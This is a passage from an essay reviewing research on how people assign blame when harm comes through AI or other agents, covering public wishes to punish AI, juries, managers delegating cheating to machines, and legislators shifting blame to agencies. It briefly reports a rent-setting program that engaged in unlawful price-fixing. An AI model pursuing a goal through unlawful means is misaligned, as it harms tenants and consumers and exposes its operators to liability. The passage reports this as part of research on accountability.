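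People may say that a machine is responsible without thinking of it as a person. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that participants saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, while strongly regarding them as tools. Active assistants received more credit than blame. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) asked 3,559 people about punishing AI systems and robots. Respondents wanted to punish them, but did not believe that this would deter anyone or satisfy the wish for retribution. They were also unwilling to let the systems own assets, which the systems would need to pay damages to victims. Danaher's account of a retribution gap predicts a similarly frustrated wish to punish.

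### Juries, managers and regulators

Unlike a student with seven punishment points, a juror spends the defendant's money rather than her own, has heard days of evidence and the judge's instructions on the law, and has to reach a verdict with other people. In many cases, her views about blame are not supposed to matter. An employer owes compensation for an employee's carelessness however innocent the employer seems, so leniency towards indirect harm should make no difference. It could matter more when a jury divides fault between defendants or sets punitive damages. The work of Paharia and colleagues suggests that a claimant's lawyer can counter it by asking the jury to compare what the company did through a supplier with the same act done by its own staff.

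The low stakes are a larger problem when applying the results to managers. Someone who will cheat for 25 cents may not cheat when she could lose her job, though a bonus thousands of times larger may also tempt her. Delegating to a machine could deter her because it may leave more evidence than a quiet word with a colleague. Other researchers have found that cheating in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling, so the task is relevant to behaviour outside the laboratory. The ranking of the methods is probably a better guide to workplaces than the percentages. Companies often give software a goal, and Köbis and colleagues cite a rent-setting program that engaged in unlawful price-fixing and whose sellers promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". They recommend avoiding controls that let people claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an order,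 and always offering the option not to delegate. That option might be popular, because 74 per cent of the participants who wrote instructions said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

Regulators and legislators delegate too. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability* describes an experiment on laws that leave policy to a government agency. Participants blamed the principal significantly less for a bad outcome when it came about through an agent, even when the agent was effectively powerless to change it. If voters react the same way, legislators could make an agency responsible for AI safety, give it no power to act, and still avoid some of the blame for an accident.
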